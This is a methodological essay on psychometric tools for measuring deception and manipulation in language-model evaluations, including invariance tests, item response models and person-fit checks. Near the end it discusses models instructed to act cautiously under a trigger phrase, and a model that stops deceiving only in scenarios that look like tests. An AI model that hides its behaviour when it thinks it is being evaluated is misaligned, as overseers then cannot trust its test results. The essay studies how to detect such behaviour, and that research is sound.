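| Version | Treatment of methods | Parameters | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlated methods | One factor per method, free to correlate | 33 | Often fails to converge |
| Uncorrelated methods | One factor per method, with no correlations | 30 | Attributes biases that graders share to the dimensions |
| Correlated errors | No method factors, but errors from the same method can correlate | 30 | Makes the same mistake, and doesn't estimate a grader's overall bias |
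| One method fewer | No factor for a chosen reference method | 28 | Treats the reference grader's halo as part of the dimensions |

In the example, the second and third versions would both give a correlation of 0.78 between deception and emotional pressure. The answer is definite because both versions assume that graders' biases are unrelated, which is doubtful when the graders are language models. Marsh and colleagues note that experts disagree about which version is best. An evaluator should probably fit several and report the range of correlations.

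### Too few models to fit

A common rule of thumb is five to ten cases per parameter, which means 165 to 330 models for the full version. Zaman and colleagues tested only six models on nine scores, so the covariance matrix has no inverse and the standard estimation method can't run. Petrova and Burden tested 24 models, which would be enough to run it on nine scores but not on their 37. Even with nine scores, there would be more parameters than models.

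Studies in this literature commonly report two measures of fit. The comparative fit index (CFI) compares a model with one in which all scores are unrelated. Its maximum is 1, and researchers usually want at least .95. The root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) measures misfit relative to the model's complexity, and .06 or less is considered good. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) describes an earlier factor analysis of 29 language models that had a CFI of .70 and an RMSEA of .26. The earlier study attributed the poor fit to its small sample.

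Using transcripts as cases solves the numerical problem, but the results then describe conversations and not models.

### The four levels of invariance

Researchers test invariance by fitting the same model to two or more groups, then adding constraints one step at a time while keeping the earlier ones.

| Level | Held equal across groups | What researchers can then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which scores belong to which dimension | The general structure, but no numbers |
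| Metric | Loadings | How the dimension relates to other variables, and the size of differences within each group |
| Scalar | Intercepts | Average levels of the dimension |
| Strict | Error variances | Raw scores, including their spread and reliability |

Researchers commonly reject a level of invariance if adding its constraints lowers the CFI by more than .01 or raises the RMSEA by more than .015. They also use a chi-squared test of the change in fit, but with large samples this test rejects invariance because of trivial differences.

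Marsh and colleagues tested all four levels of invariance across Australia, Hong Kong, Slovenia and the US. Their data on 18,047 students passed easily, and the CFI always changed by less than .003.

*In Silico Development of Psychometric Scales* (2025) reports a less clear result from questionnaire answers that language models simulated for men and women. The CFI was .954 at the configural level, .953 at the metric level, .932 at the scalar level and .931 at the strict level. The drop of .021 at the scalar step is about twice the usual limit. The researchers acknowledge limited evidence for scalar invariance but still count their hypothesis of invariance as supported. By the usual rule, the simulated men and women can be compared on correlations but not on average scores. The small drop at the strict step doesn't change this, because the strict model keeps the constraint of equal intercepts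 that lowered the fit at the scalar step.

### An intercept half a point too high

Suppose two graders score emotional pressure from 1 to 5. Their loadings are equal, but grader 2's intercept for this dimension is 0.5 higher. The last column shows what happens if grader 2 scores only models A and C while grader 1 scores only B and D.

| Model | True level | Grader 1 | Grader 2 | Average of both | One grader per model |
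|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 2.25 | 2.5 |
| B | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.8 | 2.55 | 2.3 |
| C | 2.6 | 2.6 | 3.1 | 2.85 | 3.1 |
| D | 2.9 | 2.9 | 3.4 | 3.15 | 2.9 |

If both graders score every model, the half point raises every average equally and the ranking doesn't change, but if each model gets only one grader, A moves above B and C moves above D.

The example assumes equal intercepts for deception, so the difference between graders isn't general harshness and might not show up in a grader's overall average. It also distorts comparisons between dimensions. If both graders give model C a 2.8 for deception, model C looks more deceptive than pushy in grader 1's scores, and the reverse in grader 2's.

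When only the intercept differs, the evaluator can estimate the average difference between the graders from transcripts they both score, then subtract it. If the graders' difference on a single transcript has a standard deviation of 1 point, 100 shared transcripts give a standard error of 0.1. Subtracting a constant doesn't work if the loadings differ too, because the correction needed then depends on each model's level on the factor. For example, a grader with half the usual loading would show a difference of 0.45 between models A and D instead of 0.9.

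### Applying the test to manipulation evaluations

No one seems to have published an invariance test of a manipulation benchmark. Some existing designs come closer than others to permitting one.

Testing invariance across graders requires several cues for each dimension and at least two graders scoring the same transcripts. The evaluator fits one model to all the scores, lets the errors for the same cue correlate across graders, and then holds the loadings and intercepts equal across graders. Kran and colleagues used three graders for DarkBench, but each gave a single yes-or-no label per pattern, so the loadings within a pattern can't be compared. In the Google DeepMind study, Akbulut and colleagues scored eight cues per reply with one grader, so running a second grader on the same replies would make the test possible.

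Testing invariance across environments requires the same indicators in each one. Zaman and colleagues' six environments use different scores, such as tokens kept in one and false answers in another, so there are no common loadings to hold equal. Liu and colleagues' PersuSafety is more suitable because its judge scores the same strategies in every topic. With the scores for each conversation, a researcher could test whether each strategy's loading is the same across topics.

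Invariance is harder to establish across model families. In *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026) argue that it can't be taken for granted between language models. Their example is MMLU, a knowledge test with 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. Fine-tuning a model on law would raise its score without making it more intelligent in general. Similarly, a developer who trains a model only to avoid guilt trips would lower its manipulation score, even if the model is as likely as before to manipulate people by other means.

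Testing measurement invariance across model families, with models as cases, would require dozens of models per family. Even a collection of 192 language models assembled in 2026 for a study of safety benchmarks had only 36 from Alibaba, 17 from OpenAI and six from Anthropic. It's also unclear what population such a sample represents. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) treats families as a working grouping rather than a random sample of all possible families, so its estimates of statistical uncertainty hold only under the fitted model.

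Comparisons between countries are the most promising place to test invariance. Akbulut and colleagues' nine studies averaged about 1,100 participants each, and the policy task has three indicators of persuasion (belief change, the petition and the donation). Three indicators are too few to test configural invariance, but they are enough to test metric and scalar invariance. The published counts aren't enough to run the test, because it requires knowing which participants showed more than one of these indicators.

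Scalar invariance could easily fail here. People in one country may sign petitions more readily whether or not anyone has persuaded them, which would raise that country's intercept. Fortunately, the comparison with the static cards removes this problem. If $\xi$ is how far a person is persuaded, then on a linear scale the effect of the conversation in country $c$ is:

$$\bar X_{\text{conversation}} - \bar X_{\text{cards}} = \lambda_c\,(\bar\xi_{\text{conversation}} - \bar\xi_{\text{cards}})$$

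The intercept cancels out but the loading $\lambda_c$ doesn't, so comparing effects between countries needs only metric invariance. Comparing the raw percentage who signed needs scalar invariance.

### Item response models

Item response theory models the answer to each item instead of the total score. An item could be one scenario, scored 1 if the model deceives and 0 if it doesn't. In the two-parameter version, the probability that a model with tendency $\theta$ deceives in scenario $j$ is:

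$$P(x_j = 1) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_j(\theta - b_j)}}$$

The difficulty $b_j$ is the tendency at which a model deceives half the time, and the discrimination $a_j$ determines how sharply the probability of deception rises around that point. If $b_j$ is 1 and $a_j$ is 2, the probability is 12% for a model with $\theta = 0$ and 88% for one with $\theta = 2$. If $a_j$ is only 0.5, the probabilities are 38% and 62%, so the scenario distinguishes much less between the two models. Discrimination corresponds to a loading and difficulty to an intercept.

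Item response theory suits evaluations with many scenarios and few models, and it can put models that faced different scenarios on a common scale. However, it still needs a fair number of models to estimate each item's parameters. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) split their sample of language models in half and fitted the items separately in each. The 25 most discriminating items from the first half retained only 28% of their discrimination in the second half for AdvBench and 38% for HarmBench, two tests of whether models refuse harmful requests. When an item happens to separate the observed models perfectly, its estimated discrimination grows without limit.

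They fixed much of this with Bayesian priors, which pull extreme estimates towards plausible values. Retention then rose to 68% and 76%.

An evaluator with only six models could use items already calibrated on a large group of models and estimate only those six models' tendencies. This again assumes measurement invariance, meaning that the items work the same way for both groups.

### Three factors in eight safety benchmarks

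Fonseca Rivera and colleagues collected responses from up to 192 models on eight safety benchmarks, none of which measures manipulation. They estimated each model's level on each benchmark, then ran a factor analysis on the 134 models with complete scores.

| Number of factors | Variance explained | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47% | RMSEA .32 |
| 2 | 69% | CFI .88 |
| 3 | 77% | CFI .97 |

The researchers call the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. The evidence against a single "safety" factor is strong, but the evidence for three factors rather than two is mixed. One version of parallel analysis, which compares the data with random numbers, supported three factors and another supported two. In a model fitted directly to the items, one criterion favoured two factors, but adding a third still improved predictions for held-out models. The researchers accept that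 they can't settle the number and treat "at least two" as the reliable conclusion.

Method variance could also explain the grouping, because the three factors match the types of judge.

| Factor | Benchmarks | Scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, AHB, OR-Bench-Hard | Language model |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, Do-Not-Answer | Similarity score; classifier |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench, Health-ORSC | Matching of set phrases |

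AdvBench, HarmBench and Do-Not-Answer all test refusal of harmful requests, yet each belongs to a different factor. This would be odd if the factors reflected only content, so they may partly reflect how the benchmarks are scored. The judges may also contribute to the negative correlations (−0.67 to −0.77) between OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests, and two of the other refusal benchmarks. A judge that classifies hedged answers as refusals would raise a model's score on HarmBench and lower it on OR-Bench-Hard.

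Content and scoring vary together, so the grouping doesn't prove that scoring created the factors. Scoring the stored AdvBench responses with a language model would help separate the two effects. If AdvBench then moved to the first factor, the "contextual harm" label would be hard to defend. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues describe their factor names as summaries of the loadings, "not necessarily validated constructs".

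Their method for finding unusual response patterns could also be useful in manipulation evaluations. A person-fit statistic checks whether a model's answers are plausible given its estimated level. Failing easy items while passing hard ones, for example, suggests that a model's score doesn't mean the same thing as other models' scores. The researchers instructed models to be as cautious as possible on part of HarmBench, or only when a trigger phrase appeared. With a threshold that flagged 10% of normal models, the statistic caught 80% to 100% of these runs for each version of the instruction. When models were cautious on every item, it caught only 35% of runs, because the models looked like ordinary ones with a stricter refusal policy. Comparing each model with its own earlier level caught 84% of those runs.

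A similar check might reveal a model that stops deceiving only in scenarios that look like tests. But the caution came from explicit instructions, and a model that deliberately hides its behaviour could be harder to catch.

### One latent trait or two

Desai and colleagues used an item response model to test whether two benchmarks measure the same thing. For each pair, they hid 20% of the answers and predicted them once with a single latent trait for both benchmarks and once with a separate trait for each. They used the simplest version of the model, in which every item has the same discrimination.

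They compared predictions by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher prediction than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Modeling separate traits improved the AUC by the following amounts.

| Pairs of benchmarks | Average gain |
|---|---|
| Same capability concept | 0.012 |
| Same safety concept | 0.032 |
| Both reasoning | 0.016 |
| One reasoning, one knowledge | 0.011 |
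| Both refusal | 0.021 |
| One refusal, one over-refusal | 0.062 |

The case for separate traits was at least as strong for two reasoning benchmarks as for a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark. This is consistent with the similar rankings that reasoning and knowledge benchmarks produce.

The largest gain, 0.062, could reflect one trait with two ends. A single trait in this model can only raise scores on both benchmarks or lower them on both, so it can't represent a general tendency to refuse unless the researcher first reverses one set of scores. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found such a tendency, with OR-Bench-Hard at the opposite end.

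The published intervals are very narrow, such as 0.060 to 0.064, because Desai and colleagues resampled items, not models. The intervals measure how stable the result is for these 53 models, not whether it would hold for other models.

This test would suit deception and emotional pressure if a benchmark had many yes-or-no scenarios for each and had every grader score both.

### Separating model size from capability

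A general factor may also reflect the size of the models. Kearns analysed 4,395 open models on 19 reasoning and language tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, and built a model in which size influences several latent capabilities, which in turn influence the scores:

$$B' = L\,[w \log n] + E$$

Here $B'$ contains the transformed scores, $n$ the models' parameter counts, $w$ the effect of size on each capability, $L$ the loadings and $E$ the errors. The equation leaves out the part of each capability that size doesn't explain.

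In an ordinary factor model of the raw scores, one factor accounted for 72% of the tasks' shared variance. Kearns interprets this factor as mostly a proxy for the AI models' size. In Kearns's own model, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%.

But transforming the scores, rather than adjusting for size, seems to have removed the dominant factor. Kearns adjusted each score for guessing and put it on a logit scale, which stretches differences near the ends. On a plain logit scale, for example, the gap between 90% and 99% is more than six times the gap between 50% and 59%. With this transformation and no adjustment for size, the three largest factors already accounted for 41%, 37% and 14%.

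Adding size improved the criteria that penalise complexity but slightly worsened the CFI, from .984 to .978. Kearns's model also predicted held-out tasks with a lower average error than a method based on principal components (1.156 against 1.473), but the difference wasn't significant (p = 0.64). Many models on this leaderboard are fine-tuned versions of a few base models, so the sample provides less information than the same number of independent models would.

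For manipulation evaluations, the transformation may be more useful than the adjustment for size. Deception rates often cluster near 0% or 100%, and Petrova and Burden reported a general factor based on scores on a bounded scale, so an evaluator should check whether a dominant factor persists after a suitable transformation. Adjusting for size is harder because companies rarely publish parameter counts for their leading models. A general capability score could replace size, but adjusting for it might also remove some of the effect of safety training.

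### Options when there are few models

Differential item functioning occurs when two groups with the same overall level of the measured trait tend to score differently on an item. Suppose a grader marks eight manipulative cues in thousands of replies from two model families. The table uses invented data to compare how often the grader marks a guilt appeal in each family's replies when the number of other cues is similar.

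| Other cues in the reply | Guilt appeal, family X | Guilt appeal, family Y |
|---|---|---|
| None or one | 10% | 20% |
| Two or more | 40% | 60% |

In both rows, the odds of a guilt appeal are 2.25 times as high for family Y. With $S$ as the number of other cues and $G$ as 0 for family X and 1 for family Y, a logistic regression tests the same thing:

$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 S + \beta_2 G + \beta_3 SG$$

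If $\beta_2$ differs from zero and $\beta_3$ doesn't, the item has the equivalent of a different intercept. If $\beta_3$ differs from zero, it has the equivalent of a different loading.

The result doesn't show the cause. Family Y may really use guilt more than other tactics, or the grader may be marking its apologetic style as guilt, so someone has to read a sample of the replies. The test also can't detect a grader that is equally harsh on one family across every cue, because replies are matched using that same grader's marks. The test needs only a few models because each reply counts as a case, but the conclusion then applies only to those models, and the standard errors have to account for similarity among replies from the same model.

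Bayesian estimation lets the evaluator specify that the difference between two graders' intercepts is probably small, rather than forcing the intercepts to be equal or leaving them completely free. Suppose the prior for the difference has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.3 points. If data from six models give an estimate of 0.5 with a standard error of 0.3, the combined estimate is 0.25, with a 95% interval from about −0.17 to 0.67. If data from 24 models give the same estimate with a standard error of 0.15, the combined estimate is 0.40, with an interval from about 0.14 to 0.66.

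With six models, half of the Bayesian estimate comes from the prior. The calculation always returns a result, even when the standard method fails, so an evaluator should repeat it with different priors and report how much the conclusion changes.

### Whether human psychometrics suits language models

Researchers disagree about whether tests built for people can be used on language models. Sühr and colleagues think treating a model's score on a human personality test as a human trait is a category mistake unless someone has shown measurement invariance. They gave GPT-4 a Big Five questionnaire 100 times and found that an item about being inventive had a loading of 0.25 on open-mindedness, compared with 0.60 in people. The trait therefore explained about 6% of the variance in GPT-4's answers to that item and 36% in people's.

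The human figure describes differences between people, while the GPT-4 figure describes random differences between runs of one model. Loadings can differ between the two kinds of variation even when nothing is wrong with the questionnaire. Sühr and colleagues acknowledge that treating a model as a population is disputable, and they list whether to treat it as an individual or a population as an open problem.

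Bai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality*, argue that invariance tests are too strict, noting that personality tests often fail to show full invariance even between human populations. They study models that role-play people with detailed life stories. In their view, factor models examine fine detail when the field needs a broader way to see whether simulations are improving. They therefore compare how simulated and real personality traits change with age.

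That is reasonable for tracking the progress of a simulation, but it doesn't justify comparing scores when invariance fails. The difficulty of achieving full invariance among people better supports using partial invariance, in which the researcher lets a few faulty items differ between groups and compares the groups on the rest. Bai and colleagues cite cross-cultural research that did this successfully.

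Models can reproduce the human factor structure, but whether they do depends on both the model and the prompt. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) gave models information about real people and compared the models' answers to a personality questionnaire with the people's own. Given only demographic information, Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss-120b grouped the items as people did, while DeepSeek V4-Flash did so only after one item was removed. Qwen 3.5 Plus failed this configural test when it received results from experiments on reasoning biases instead.

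Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, takes a position between the two. Lin requires invariance when researchers interpret a difference in average scores as a difference in the construct, including when they compare models. But a poor factor structure may mean that the questionnaire is the wrong method rather than that the construct is absent. Lin suggests giving models scenarios in which they make choices instead of asking them abstract questions about themselves.

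The objection to borrowed human tests has less force for most manipulation evaluations, because they already use scenarios and define their constructs for AI systems. Sühr and colleagues' argument about invariance between models still applies, because a claim that one model is more manipulative than another assumes that the score means the same for both, wherever the test came from. A claim that one model lied in more of a fixed set of scenarios needs much weaker assumptions, because it describes only what the models did, not an underlying tendency.

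Sühr and colleagues also mention that researchers can rerun the same AI model with one thing changed, which psychologists can't do with a person. With six or 24 AI models, an evaluator will usually learn more from changing the grader or rewriting a cue than from fitting a factor model with 33 parameters.
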